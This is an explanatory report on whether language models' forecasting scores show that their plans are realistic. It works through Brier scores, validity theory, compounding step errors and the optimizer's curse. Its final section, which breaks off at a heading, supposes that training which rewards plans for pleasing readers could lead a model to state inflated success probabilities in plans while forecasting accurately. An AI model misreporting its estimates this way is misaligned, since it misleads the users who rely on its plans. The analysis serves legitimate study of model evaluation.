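# Do good forecasting scores show that a language model's plans are realistic?

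## Forecasting scores, realistic plans and the claim that links them

Large language models are computer programs that learn from text and answer requests in ordinary language. Many of those requests concern the future. Suppose that in December a user asks a model how likely a certain private company is to file for a stock listing by 31 March, and the model answers 30%. The user then asks for a plan to move a firm's billing software from its own servers to a cloud provider. The model writes an eleven-step plan for two engineers to finish in six weeks on a budget of $90,000.

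On 1 April anyone can check the public register to see whether the company filed. The listing question then becomes a resolved forecasting question, which is a question about a future event whose answer is now known and whose criteria, including what counts as a yes and by what date, were fixed in advance. A tester can put hundreds of these questions to every model, wait for the answers, and compute a score at little expense. The best models now forecast about as well as expert humans on such questions.

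A migration plan is rarely checked this way. Nobody learns whether the six-week estimate was right unless two engineers do the work, and they will probably depart from the plan, which makes it unclear whether the result reflects the original plan or their changes. Even if five models each write a plan, the firm can migrate only once. Checking estimates is expensive even when the tasks are short and AI agents (models that act on a computer through tools) do them. In *AgentTime*, Ofengenden and Andriushchenko (2026) had three agents estimate how long each of 222 tasks would take them, and then ran the tasks. The median run lasted between 6 and 13 minutes, depending on the agent. At list prices, the runs cost about $10,000.

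Whether a good forecasting score is a reason to trust a language model's plans depends on what the score measures, what "realistic" means for a plan, and how much someone wants to infer. Records of executed plans are scarce, so people may be tempted to rely on forecasting scores, which are plentiful.

### What a forecasting score measures

A forecaster is well calibrated when events happen about as often as the stated probabilities imply. For example, about 70% of the events given a 70% chance should happen. The usual overall measure of forecasts is the Brier score, the mean squared difference between stated probabilities and outcomes, where an outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A forecast of 0.7 scores 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it does not. Lower scores are better, and a forecaster who always answers 0.5 scores 0.25.

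The Brier score comes from weather forecasting. In *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, Brier (1950) wanted a measure that would not tempt forecasters to misreport their beliefs. He summed the squared gaps between forecast and outcome for both rain and no rain, so his figures are double the modern ones. He also warned that a good match between stated probabilities and observed frequencies does not by itself show that forecasts are useful.

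For example, suppose 30 out of 100 events happen. Forecaster A gives every event a probability of 0.3. Forecaster B gives 0.1 to 60 events, of which 6 happen, and 0.6 to the other 40, of which 24 happen. Both are perfectly calibrated. A's Brier score is 0.21 and B's is 0.15, where lower is better. Only B's forecasts give anyone a reason to treat one event differently from another.

Murphy (1973), in *A New Vector Partition of the Probability Score*, split the score into parts that separate these qualities:

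Brier score = reliability − resolution + uncertainty

The reliability and resolution terms are calculated by grouping questions that the forecaster gave the same probability. Reliability is the squared gap between that probability and the share of events in the group that happened, averaged across groups and weighted by group size. It measures miscalibration, so despite its name a small value is good. Resolution is the squared gap between each group's share and the overall share, averaged in the same way. It measures how well the forecasts separate events that happen from events that do not. Uncertainty is the overall share times one minus itself, here 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21. B's resolution is 0.6 × (0.1 − 0.3)² + 0.4 × (0.6 − 0.3)² = 0.06, which accounts for all of B's lead over A.

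Two more forecasters, C and D, sort the questions exactly as B does, but C gives every probability 0.1 too high and D gives every probability 0.1 too low.

| Forecaster | On 60 questions (6 happen) | On 40 questions (24 happen) | Reliability | Resolution | Uncertainty | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0 | 0 | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| B | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.06 | 0.21 | 0.15 |
| C | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.01 | 0.06 | 0.21 | 0.16 |
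| D | 0.0 | 0.5 | 0.01 | 0.06 | 0.21 | 0.16 |

C and D are miscalibrated but still score clearly better than A, and their fault is easier to correct. The meteorologists Zhu and Ebert explain that a statistical correction can always restore reliability in principle but cannot improve resolution. Subtracting 0.1 from each of C's forecasts gives B's forecasts, but no correction can turn A's identical forecasts into B's. Siegert (2016) shows algebraically, in *Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition*, that the reliability term equals the improvement in Brier score a forecaster would get from recalibration, and that the resolution term equals the recalibrated forecasts' improvement over a constant forecast of the overall share.

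The uncertainty term in the Brier score depends only on the questions. If only 5 of 100 events happen, a forecaster who gives each one a probability of 0.05 scores 0.0475 without any insight into which ones will. Comparing models' Brier scores therefore means little unless the models answered the same questions.

### What makes a plan realistic

In this report, plan realism means how closely a plan's stated or implied success, duration, cost and results match what happens when someone carries it out. Each can be expressed as a number.

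The basic measure for predictions of success is overconfidence, the mean predicted success rate minus the actual success rate. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) uses this definition for coding agents. On 100 software tasks, agents running OpenAI's GPT-5.2-Codex reviewed finished patches and estimated a 73% chance of success on average. The actual rate was 35%, so overconfidence was 38 percentage points. Discrimination is a separate measure of whether a model gives higher probabilities to attempts that succeed than to those that fail. It is usually measured by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen success received a higher estimate than a randomly chosen failure. Random guessing would score 0.5, and the same reviewers scored 0.58.

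Overconfidence and discrimination can change independently, as reliability and resolution can. When Kaddour and colleagues told the GPT reviewers to look for bugs before giving an estimate, the reviewers' confidence fell by 0.11 on patches that worked and by 0.12 on patches that did not. The reviewers became less overconfident but no better at telling working patches from faulty ones.

For time and cost, a convenient measure of error is the natural logarithm of the ratio of the actual figure to the estimate. If the six-week migration takes twelve weeks, the log ratio is ln 2, or 0.69. If it takes three weeks, the log ratio is −0.69. In ordinary percentages, these errors are +100% and −50%, which average to a 25% overrun even though the estimate was off by a factor of two in both cases, once too low and once too high.

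The direction of a model's errors matters because a consistent error can be corrected. A manager who knows that a model's plans regularly take 50% longer than stated can multiply the estimates by 1.5. That doesn't work when the errors scatter in both directions, yet the two cases look the same in an average that ignores direction. In *AgentTime*, Ofengenden and Andriushchenko divide the forecast by the actual runtime, so a ratio above 1 means the agent overestimated. Forecasts by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol missed by a typical factor of 3.8 and were about 3 times too high on balance. Forecasts by Anthropic's Fable 5.1 missed by a typical factor of 2.6 but were only 1.3 times too high on balance, because many of the overestimates and underestimates cancelled out. Dividing by 3 would remove a steady bias from Sol's forecasts, but a similar correction would improve Fable's much less. Both agents overestimated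 on balance, whereas people tend to underestimate how long their own tasks will take (the planning fallacy), so the direction of the error can't be assumed.

Promised results should be compared with delivered results separately from time. If the plan promised to move 40 billing reports and the engineers moved 31, they may well have finished in exactly six weeks by leaving nine behind. A log ratio of zero for time would then make the plan look more realistic than it was.

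This arithmetic requires first deciding what "six weeks" means and who will do the work. If six weeks is a middle estimate, about half of such plans should run late; if it is a deadline the team should meet nine times in ten, most should finish early. A plan that doesn't say who will do the work is also ambiguous. In a preliminary study, Ofengenden and Andriushchenko found that the earlier model Fable 5 gave estimates about four times longer when asked about a skilled human professional than when asked about itself.

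Realism is also a stricter standard than feasibility. A plan is feasible if it can be carried out as written. Suppose each of the eleven migration steps has a 90% chance of finishing on time, delays are independent, and the schedule has no slack. Every step is sensible and the whole plan can be done in six weeks, but the chance that all eleven steps finish on time is only 0.9^11, or about 31%. A reviewer who looked only for impossible steps would miss this problem. A plan can also be unrealistic because it is too cautious. If it allows six months for six weeks' work, it is feasible and almost sure to succeed, but its schedule is about four times too long.

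### When one test can speak for something else

Psychologists have long had to ask what they can conclude from a test score, and *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) is the classic treatment of the question. In the simplest case, an investigator gives people a test, independently measures the outcome of interest (the criterion) for the same people, and computes the correlation between the two. Cronbach and Meehl note that a score on a block test may predict something an employer cares about, even though the employer doesn't care whether a worker can manipulate blocks. Criterion validity is the degree to which a test score predicts the outcome it is used to stand for.

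Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the quality it is said to measure. It has to be examined when no available outcome fully defines that quality. Cronbach and Meehl imagine a test that correlates 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they hear that they have failed an exam. To report how well the test predicts sweating, a researcher needs only that figure and the conditions of the experiment. Claiming that the test measures proneness to anxiety requires further evidence, because it might measure academic ambition instead. In their example, the test also correlates 0.68 with an established anxiety scale and hardly at all with social class or vocational aims, which makes the ambition explanation hard to defend.

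Researchers who test language models have adopted this vocabulary, but not always the practices that go with it. For *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) had 29 expert reviewers examine 445 benchmarks, the standard tests researchers use to compare models. Only 53.4% of the benchmark articles presented evidence that the benchmark measured what it was meant to measure, and 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Fewer than one in ten benchmarks used complete real-world tasks.

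The kinds of validity that Bean and colleagues distinguish apply readily to forecasts and plans. Content validity requires test items to represent all the important aspects of the quality being tested. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) warns that an evaluation may cover only an easily measurable subset of these aspects. Forecasting questions are designed to cover the part of thinking about the future that is easy to mark, and a set about elections, share prices and company filings may contain nothing about how long it takes to move a database. Convergent validity would require forecasting scores to agree with other tests of realistic judgement. Discriminant validity would require them to correlate only weakly with tests of different things, such as general knowledge. Criterion validity, the most direct of these here, would require forecasting scores to predict the measured errors of plans.

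Discriminant validity is probably the hardest to establish, because large models tend to do better than small ones at nearly everything. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, found that when researchers infer underlying abilities from many benchmark scores, using the methods psychologists use on people, the supposed abilities largely reflect model size. Forecasting and planning could be correlated for the same reason, with no special link between the two.

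Forecasting scores may also fail to indicate realistic plans even if they reflect good judgement about the future and good judgement makes for realistic plans. *When benchmark inferences do not compose* (2026) asks what justifies joining the stages of this kind of argument. A positive correlation at each stage is not enough, because if forecasting correlates 0.6 with judgement and judgement correlates 0.6 with plan realism, the correlation between forecasting and plan realism can lie anywhere from −0.28 to 1.

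### Three strengths of claim

*Measurement to Meaning* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) treats validity as depending on the claim, so the same score can support a modest claim but not an ambitious one. For example, success on olympiad mathematics problems is fair evidence that a model can answer textbook algebra questions but poor evidence of human-level reasoning. The wider the gap between what was measured and what is claimed, the stronger the evidence has to be. "Good forecasters write realistic plans" covers at least three claims, each further than the last from what forecasting scores measure.

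The weakest claim is that forecasting scores rank models by plan realism, so that of two models, the one with the better score usually writes plans that come closer to what happens. To test this ranking claim, researchers need a group of models that have answered the same forecasting questions and written plans for the same tasks, with the plans carried out. The group cannot be very small, because with three models the two rankings would match by chance one time in six. With six models, they would match by chance one time in 720. The group should also include models of similar general ability, or researchers should check whether forecasting scores improve on the ranking a general benchmark gives. If they do not, the ranking claim may still be true, but the forecasting test adds no information about plan realism beyond what the benchmark provides.

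A stronger claim is that forecasting scores predict the size and direction of plan errors, for instance that models scoring around 0.15 write plans that overrun by about 40%. Comparing rank order can't test this claim, so researchers would have to fit the relation on some models and tasks, then predict signed errors for others before anyone carries out the plans. The Brier score doesn't show the direction of forecast errors, because squaring removes the sign. C and D above both score 0.16, though one sets every probability too high and the other too low. Even a signed summary of forecasts wouldn't directly measure optimism, since giving a bankruptcy a high probability is not optimistic. Researchers would also have to code which outcomes are desirable, and then show that a model's optimism about companies and elections reappears, at a similar strength, in its own schedules.

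The strongest claim is that forecasting scores can replace checking plans against outcomes. Cronbach and Meehl say that for one test to stand in for another, the two must correlate so highly that almost no reliable variation in either is independent of the other. A correlation of 0.9 would be remarkable in this field, but it would still leave 19% of the variance unshared. Even a high correlation across models would not be enough, because a model's forecasting score is the same for its best plan and its worst, and the firm with the billing software wants to know about one plan. The evidence would also have to show that realistic plans can be distinguished from unrealistic ones by the same model, on the kinds of task where people intend to stop checking.

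Such replacements sometimes succeed. Cronbach and Meehl give the example of the thermometer, which people first valued because its readings agreed with how hot things felt. It later replaced touch as the standard because it gave more regular results and fit a theory of heat. Forecasting scores are a different case, because touch was only a rough guide to temperature, while the week the migration finishes is exactly what the plan was meant to predict. A defender of the scores could argue that they, like the thermometer, give more regular results, since an average over hundreds of questions is much steadier than a single project's outcome, which is partly luck. But that luck is a reason to check more plans.

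## How a forecast of an outside event differs from an estimate in a plan

Forecasting a stock listing and estimating the length of a software migration require much the same thinking. For the listing, a model should start from how often companies at that stage file within a few months, adjust for what it knows about this company, and give a probability. For the migration, it should start from how long similar projects took, adjust for the age of the database and the experience of the two engineers, and indicate how sure it is. A model that neglects base rates or is overconfident in one task will probably make the same mistake in the other.

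Some forecasting questions are about plans. Forecasters who are asked whether a rail line will open by June, for example, have to judge a schedule, though one that somebody else wrote. In an ideal case, good forecasting does imply an ability to plan realistically, because a forecaster who knew the right probability of every event, given every action anyone might take, would need no further skill to write realistic plans.

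Forecasting scores cover only a sample of events that other people chose and that the model's answers can't affect. Estimates in plans differ from forecasts of these events because the planner has some control over the outcome, one estimate combines many smaller ones, and planners tend to put forward whichever plan looks best.

### When an estimate affects its own outcome

A model's forecast of a 30% chance that the company will file for a listing has no effect on whether it files, but an estimate that a migration will take six weeks can easily affect the migration. The manager might promise customers a date based on the estimate, and the engineers would then pace themselves to meet it. They may skip some testing if they fall behind, or spend the spare time on polish if they are ahead. Once the estimate becomes a target, its accuracy depends partly on how people respond to it.

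People can also revise or abandon a plan. Suppose a firm starts 100 projects, of which 50 would succeed if every project ran to the end. Halfway through, managers cancel 30 that would have failed. If they count only the projects they finished, 50 out of 70 succeeded, or 71%. Whether an estimate of 50% was realistic then depends on whether a cancelled project counts as a failure. A forecasting question has to set rules for such cases in advance, but a plan usually doesn't.

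Researchers call a prediction performative if it influences the outcome it predicts. Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, traces the worry about such predictions to the economist Oskar Morgenstern, who argued in 1928 that accurate public forecasts of the economy are generally impossible because people's reactions can falsify them. In 1954 Herbert Simon, and separately Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, proved that calibrated predictions can still exist. For example, suppose a team relaxes when it hears that its project is likely to succeed, so that a stated chance of *p* produces an actual chance of 1.2 − 0.6*p* (for *p* between 0.5 and 1). Announcing 90% then produces a 66% chance of success and announcing 50% produces a 90% chance, but announcing 75% produces a 75% chance, so that forecast is calibrated.

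Perdomo's own result is that an algorithm can find such predictions efficiently, even when people respond abruptly. The algorithm doesn't need to know in advance how they will respond, but it does need to make predictions, let people act on them and observe the results. The calibration error that his guarantee allows includes the term

√((log |C| + log(1/δ)) / n)

where n is the number of observed outcomes, |C| is the number of tests that the predictions must pass, and δ is the chance that the guarantee fails. With 20 tests and a 5% chance of failure, this term is 0.24 after 100 outcomes and 0.024 after 10,000. A real planner might learn much faster than this worst-case bound implies. Still, the outcomes have to come from plans that people acted on. News questions add nothing to n, because the model's forecasts didn't change the news.

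Calibration is also less of an achievement when predictions affect outcomes. A firm might give each project just enough staff to make its stated chance of success come true, so that half the projects given 50% succeed, and 90% of those given 90%. A planner who gives every project 50% would then be perfectly calibrated, and so would one who gives every project 90%. The first planner's Brier score would be 0.25, the worst that anyone could get at this firm, and the second's would be 0.09. Perdomo proves that when predictions affect outcomes, a predictor can meet very demanding definitions of calibration, passing every test of whether its probabilities match outcomes, while explaining none of the variation in those outcomes. The 50% planner's estimates are realistic, but they lead the firm to lose projects that it could have saved.

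Control over the work can also make a plan more realistic. Engineers who are a day behind can work on Saturday to catch up, but an election forecaster has no similar way to make a forecast come true. A planner who allows some slack and keeps adjusting may meet its dates more reliably than any forecaster predicts outside events. But a score on outside events doesn't measure how well the planner uses that control.

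### Whether an agent can predict its own choices

The philosophers Wolfgang Spohn and Isaac Levi thought that an agent still deciding whether to start the migration cannot sensibly have a probability that it will. Their position goes by the slogan "deliberation crowds out prediction".

Levi (2007), in *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction*, uses a betting argument to conclude that agents should not assign probabilities to their own choices while they are still deciding. Suppose an agent prefers option *a* to option *b* and is offered a bet that pays $100 if it chooses *a*. The agent can choose *a* and collect the money, so the bet is worth any price up to $100. If the price an agent would pay measures its probability, the agent must be certain that it will choose *a*. Option *b* is then no longer a real possibility, and the agent has nothing left to decide. Levi rejects such probabilities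 to keep rational choice from becoming empty in this way.

Spohn's main argument is that, to choose well, an agent needs to know how much it likes each option. This depends on what the agent believes would result from the option, not on the probability that it will choose that option.

Hájek, in *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction*, rejects both arguments. He denies that betting prices always reveal beliefs, because a bet can affect the event. He is confident that he will fall asleep tonight, but would be much less confident if a million dollars depended on it. People also have evidence about their own choices, such as their past choices in similar situations. Some decision theories also use probabilities for an agent's own choices. In Brian Skyrms's account, an agent deliberates by repeatedly raising the probability of options that look better than its current mixture, until one of them is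 nearly certain.

The two sides disagree less than the slogan suggests. Levi accepts that an agent could have probabilities for its options without contradiction, and objects only to using them to calculate the options' value. *Ramsey and Joyce on deliberation and prediction* argues that such disagreements are often about how philosophers use words like "intention", "prediction" and "belief".

A plan needs an estimate of the chance of success if the agent tries, and the dispute over whether deliberating agents can predict their own choices barely affects that estimate. Levi's argument covers only acts that the agent is sure to carry out once it chooses them. He explicitly sets aside cases where an agent might choose an act and then fail to perform it, in his reply to Wlodek Rabinowicz, whose *Does Practical deliberation Crowd Out Self-Prediction?* had criticised the betting arguments. Finishing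 a migration in six weeks is always such a case, because the agent can choose to start but can't choose whether the old database will export cleanly. Spohn's account requires beliefs about what would result from each act. *Does deliberation limit prediction?* (2019) includes a reply to the crowding-out argument, which states formally that the probability of a result given an act does not depend on how likely the act is.

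A long plan also includes choices that the agent will make later, such as whether to keep going after a bad fourth week. Levi allows agents to predict choices that they are not currently deliberating about, so even on his strict view, an agent can estimate how likely it is to persist. A realistic plan ought to take that estimate into account.

Comparing forecasts with plans requires separating the chance that someone tries from the chance that they succeed if they try. Suppose a firm has a 60% chance of starting its migration this quarter and, if it starts, a 50% chance of finishing on time. An outsider should forecast a 30% chance that the firm finishes on time, while the firm's plan should give 50% because it assumes the firm will start. A model could make good forecasts for outsiders by knowing which firms never start, but that knowledge doesn't help a firm that has already decided to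 go ahead.

### Who carries out the plan

If a user asks a model for a plan and two engineers carry it out, the model can't speed up their work or change course partway through. Estimating their finishing date is then close to forecasting an outside event, so a good forecasting score should be stronger evidence that the estimate is realistic than if the model carried out the plan itself. The tasks still differ because the model chose the steps, its estimate may become the engineers' target, and the estimate assumes that they follow the plan.

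A model that executes its own plan has much more control over the outcome. It can retry a failed step, switch to an easier method or decide that the work is good enough. To estimate its chances, it has to know its own abilities, but its training text may describe only older and weaker models. Questions about elections and company filings hardly test whether a model knows what it can do. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko found that Fable 5 gave much longer time estimates for a human professional than for itself. This suggests that models distinguish between their own work and a person's, but it doesn't show that they estimate either correctly. People also judge their own projects differently from other people's.

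So a forecasting score is better evidence about a plan for the user's engineers than about a plan the model will carry out. Someone who has confirmed that good scores indicate realistic plans for people would have to check this again for plans that agents will carry out.

### How small errors multiply

Most forecasting questions ask for one probability, and a mistake in one answer has no effect on the next. A plan succeeds only if every necessary step succeeds, so errors in the steps can build up.

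A plan with ten necessary steps whose outcomes are independent succeeds about 60% of the time if each step has a 95% chance of success, but only about 35% of the time if each has a 90% chance. A model that estimates a 95% chance for each step when the real chance is 90% therefore overstates the plan's chance of success by 25 percentage points.

The same mistake barely changes a forecasting score. When an event has probability *p* and the forecaster states *q*, the expected Brier score is *p*(1 − *p*) + (*q* − *p*)². If the true probability is 0.90, a forecast of 0.90 has an expected score of 0.0900 and a forecast of 0.95 has an expected score of 0.0925, a penalty of 0.0025 per question. Luck easily hides a difference that small. Even if two forecasters answered the same questions, one always saying 0.90 and the other 0.95, a tester would need about 580 questions before the expected gap between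 their scores reached twice its standard error. If the tester instead scored forecasts for whole plans, overstating the chance of success by 25 points would add a penalty of about 0.0625, which is 25 times as large.

Small errors in a plan's estimates compound when they all go in the same direction, but largely cancel out when some are too high and others too low. Suppose the model gives 95% to five of the steps and 85% to the other five, when all ten really have a 90% chance. The product is 34%, which is almost exactly right, even though the Brier penalty on each step is 0.0025, the same as when the errors all go in one direction.

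A model may also leave steps out. Suppose the plan above needs two unlisted steps, such as getting security approval and retraining the billing staff, and each also has a 90% chance. The real chance of success is then 0.90^12, or 28%. A model that gave each of the ten listed steps 95% would estimate 60%, which is 32 points too high. Answers to forecasting questions can't reveal this mistake, because the person who wrote the question has already specified the event.

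The most doubtful assumption in this arithmetic is that steps succeed or fail independently, since steps in the same project share a team, a budget and a database. Suppose half of all migrations start from a tidy database, where each step has a 98% chance of success, and half from a messy one, where each step has an 82% chance. Across all migrations, 90% of steps succeed, as before. But 82% of the tidy projects and 14% of the messy ones complete all ten steps, so 48% of plans succeed.

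| Steps | Chance of success per step | Relation between steps | Chance that all succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 95% | Independent | 60% |
| 10 | 90% | Independent | 35% |
| 12 | 90% | Independent | 28% |
| 10 | 98% in half of projects, 82% in the rest | Depend on the same database | 48% |
| 10 | 90% | All succeed or all fail together | 90% |

A forecaster who gave every one of those steps a 90% chance would be perfectly calibrated on steps, but multiplying the forecasts would give 35% for plans that succeed 48% of the time, so this time the error is pessimistic. If the steps all succeeded or failed together, the plan's chance would be 90%. If instead every project failed at exactly one step, and at each step equally often, 90% of steps would still succeed but no plan would. The chance of the whole plan could therefore be anywhere between 0 and 90%, even with perfect calibration on single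 steps. To narrow that range, the planner has to know how one step's success changes the chances of the next.

Correlation between steps has the opposite effect on a plan's duration, where it makes long overruns more likely. Suppose a plan has ten steps that each take three working days on average, with a standard deviation of one day, so the whole plan averages six weeks. If the steps' durations are independent and roughly normally distributed, the plan will overrun by two weeks or more less than once in a thousand projects. If the correlation between any two steps is 0.3, it will do so about once in 20. The average is six weeks in both cases, so a planner who wrongly assumes independence can get the average right and still greatly underestimate the risk of a long overrun.

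An agent also has some control over whether its plan succeeds, because it can retry steps that fail. If it can retry each 90% step once, and the second attempt is independent of the first, each step's chance of success rises to 99% and the plan's to 90%. This is a good reason not to assume that long plans are hopeless. But the gain depends on the agent noticing that a step has failed, and it mostly disappears if the second attempt fails for the same reason as the first.

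### Compound events and risks that nobody lists

People seem to be bad at this arithmetic when they do it by intuition. In *On the subjective probability of compound events* (1973), Maya Bar-Hillel had subjects choose between gambles, one depending on a single event and the other on a series of events. Their judgements of the series leaned towards the probability of the individual events, so they overestimated the chance that all of them would happen and underestimated the chance that at least one would. If a plan has ten independent steps, each with a 90% chance of success, the chance that all ten succeed is 35%, and the same bias would push an intuitive estimate up towards 90%. Ten independent 10% risks may each look minor, but there is a 65% chance that at least one of them will occur.

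How someone describes an event also affects how likely it seems. Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler's *Support Theory* (1994) explains this by attaching probabilities to descriptions of events instead of the events themselves. The judged probability of one description against another is its share of their combined support, where support is the strength of the evidence that comes to mind:

judged probability of A over B = s(A) / (s(A) + s(B))

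Suppose "the migration finishes on time" has a support of 6 and "something delays it" has a support of 2. The judged chance of finishing on time is 6/8, or 75%. Suppose someone then replaces "something" with a list of causes: the vendor is late, the old records contain errors, or the security team withholds approval. If these have supports of 1.5, 1 and 1, the judged chance falls to 6/9.5, or 63%, even though nobody has learned anything new about the project. Tversky and Koehler's experiments confirmed that people tend to judge a hypothesis more likely when it is spelled out and less likely when the alternative is.

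A typical plan describes the steps to success in detail and covers failure with a line about "unforeseen delays", which is the wrong emphasis for estimating its chances. If language models share the human tendency to judge an outcome more likely when it is described in more detail, then writing a more detailed plan could raise their confidence without improving the plan. Detail could also lower their confidence by bringing obstacles to mind. A long list of risks doesn't guarantee a better estimate either, because a planner could give too much weight to each one. A planner decides what to list, whereas someone who answers a forecasting question receives a description that somebody else wrote. A model could therefore score well on forecasting questions even if the descriptions it writes in its own plans badly distort its estimates.

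Tversky and Koehler also found that the effect is weaker when people judge frequencies instead of probabilities. This suggests asking a model how many of 100 similar migrations would finish on time, as well as how likely this one is to. The frequency question also lets a model with good base rates treat the whole plan as one event instead of multiplying the probabilities of its steps. This may be the best use of the model's forecasting skill for a common kind of project, but it works less well for unusual plans and doesn't show which step is likely to fail.

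### Checking forecasts against one another

If a model has to combine probabilities, its answers can at least be consistent. Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, tested this without waiting for outcomes. They took questions from prediction sites and from news articles, and generated related questions whose probabilities must obey some rule. The simplest rule is that the probabilities of an event and its opposite must add up to 1. The two most relevant to plans are

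P(A) × P(B given A) = P(A and B)

P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B) = P(A and B and C)

These are the rules for chaining steps that are not independent. The researchers measured each violation by how much a trader could be sure of winning by betting against the inconsistent forecasts. A forecaster failed a check if the violation was at least as bad as giving an event a 50% chance and its opposite a 60% chance.

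The results give some support for judging a model's plans by its forecasts. Across forecasters based on eight models, violations of the two-event rule correlated 0.92 with Brier scores on the prediction-site questions and 0.71 on the news questions. For the three-event rule, the correlations were 0.78 and 0.75. So the forecasters with better scores also tended to be better at the calculation that a plan requires. General ability doesn't obviously explain all of this, because error rates on a college-level part of MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, correlated only 0.55 and 0.38 with the same Brier scores. However, Paleka and colleagues tested few models, and they note that the correlation is partly due to better models being better at both tasks.

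The models also broke the rules often. OpenAI's o1-mini, one of the best reasoning models at the time of the tests, failed the two-event check on 41% of the prediction-site sets and 66% of the news sets. Today's models forecast much better and may be more consistent too. But these checks involved only two or three events, and inconsistencies have many more chances to build up in a ten-step plan.

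Forecasts can also be consistent without being accurate. When Paleka and colleagues adjusted GPT-4o-mini's forecasts to satisfy one consistency rule, the forecasts followed that rule more closely but did not reliably improve on other rules or become more accurate. In the ten-step example, a model could give each step 95% and the whole plan 60%, which are consistent with each other, though the plan's real chance is 35%, or 28% with the forgotten steps. Support theory describes a similar problem in people. When "on time" and "late" are the only two possibilities, their judged chances add up to 1 as they should, even if a vague description of "late" has made both wrong.

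### Picking the plan that looks best

A planner usually considers several approaches and recommends the most promising. This is sensible, but it creates a bias even if every estimate is fair.

Suppose a model drafts ten plans, each with a 50% chance of success. Its estimates are right on average, but their errors are independent and normally distributed, with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. The model recommends the plan with the highest estimate. The largest of ten such errors averages 1.54 standard deviations, so the model will, on average, give about a 65% chance to a plan that has a 50% chance. The average overestimate would be 5.6 points with two plans and 8.5 points with three. Smith and Winkler (2006) named this effect in *The Optimizer's Curse* and showed that people who choose options by their estimated value should expect to be disappointed on average.

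A short proof in Ben-Haim's *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (2019) shows that the bias can't be towards pessimism. The proof compares the plan the model picked with the plan that is really best, which may be the same one. The picked plan has at least as high an estimate, since that is why the model picked it, and its true value is no higher. The estimate minus the true value is therefore at least as large for the picked plan as for the best plan. This difference averages zero for the best plan, so it averages zero or more for the picked plan.

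Forecasters avoid this problem when they answer every question in a fixed set, because their score then includes their underestimates as well as their overestimates. A planner, however, discards most of the plans it underestimated. A forecaster who bet only on the events that looked most underpriced would have the same problem as the planner.

The bias is largest when the candidate plans are equally good, because their estimates then differ only because of error. Smith and Winkler (2007), in *Correction to: "The Optimizer's Curse"*, give revised figures for three options whose true values are evenly spaced. When the spacing is one standard error, the expected disappointment is 0.54 standard errors, not the 0.22 in their original paper, and the chooser picks the best option 73% of the time. When the spacing is two standard errors, the expected disappointment falls to 0.21 standard errors.

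The bias is also smaller when the estimates share errors. If a model is wrong about the state of the database, it will be wrong about every migration plan in the same way, so the mistake won't affect which plan wins. With a correlation of 0.5 between the errors, the winner of ten equal plans is overrated by about 11 points instead of 15. One model's estimates of ten plans for the same job probably share a good deal of error. But the shared error can itself be optimistic, and comparing the plans won't reveal it.

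Selection can also inflate the estimate for a single plan. A post on Columbia University's statistics blog, also called *The optimizer's curse* (2026), considers a decision tree in which each possible outcome leads to a later choice between two options. If the planner values every branch by the option that looks better, each branch is overvalued on average. Averaging over the branches doesn't cancel the errors, since they tend in the same direction. A migration plan that allows for three possible problems and assumes the best-looking remedy will be used for each could therefore be too optimistic even if nobody compared it with another plan.

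Smith and Winkler's remedy, which *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* explains for general readers, is to treat each estimate as a noisy measurement and use Bayes' rule to combine it with what the planner already knew about such plans. Suppose the true chances of success for candidate plans average 50%, with a standard deviation of 10 points, and the estimates have a standard error of 10 points. A raw estimate of 70% should then shrink halfway to the average, to 60%. Plans with a corrected estimate of 60% succeed 60% of the time, even if they were chosen because of that estimate, since the correction already allows for the luck that raised their raw estimates.

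A planner avoids the curse if its estimates are calibrated over the pool of candidate plans. Strictly, each estimate must be calibrated given all the others, because the rival estimates may contain information about the winning plan. A defender of forecasting scores could then argue that the best models are demonstrably well calibrated, so the plans they choose should be safe from the curse.

How far a model should shrink its estimates toward the average depends on the pool they come from. Ben-Haim raises the general problem when he asks where a planner would get the probability distributions that the remedy needs. News questions range from near certainties to long shots. Suppose their true probabilities have a standard deviation of 25 points and a model's raw estimates have a standard error of 10. To be calibrated, the model should keep 86% of each estimate's distance from the average. Ten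 plans that one model wrote for one migration are probably much more alike. If their true probabilities have a standard deviation of only 5 points, the model should keep just 20% of that distance. A model that still kept 86% would give the best-looking of the ten plans about a 65% chance of success, when plans chosen this way succeed about 53% of the time. It would be 11 or 12 points too optimistic about the plans it recommends, even though it is perfectly calibrated on news questions.

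A capable model might recognise that its candidates are similar and shrink its estimates accordingly. A score on news questions doesn't test whether it does, because the tester chose those questions without looking at the model's estimates.

Statisticians have other corrections, and which works best also depends on the candidates. *Valuing Winners* (2026) finds that cross-fitting, which uses separate portions of the data to choose an option and to estimate its value, performs best when the options are similar, while resampling methods often do well when they differ moderately. The nearest equivalent to cross-fitting for plans is to choose one and then estimate its chances again. This removes the bias if the new errors are independent of the old ones. If the same model makes both estimates and half the variance in its errors carries over, the winner of the ten equal plans is still overrated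 by about 8 points. A second model, or an engineer who never saw the first estimate, would be a better judge. A firm that records the model's estimated chance of success for each plan it carries out, and whether it succeeded, can measure directly how far its chosen plans fall short of the estimates.

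## What forecasts and plans are rewarded for

Compounding errors and the optimizer's curse can make a plan unrealistic even if the model always states its best estimate of each probability. Training could also teach a model to state probabilities that differ from its best estimates. Developers train models partly by reinforcement learning, in which a scoring system rewards the model's answers and training makes highly rewarded kinds of answer more common. If forecasts are rewarded for accuracy and plans for pleasing the reader, the same model could learn to state accurate probabilities in forecasts and inflated ones in plans.

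### Why the Brier score rewards honesty

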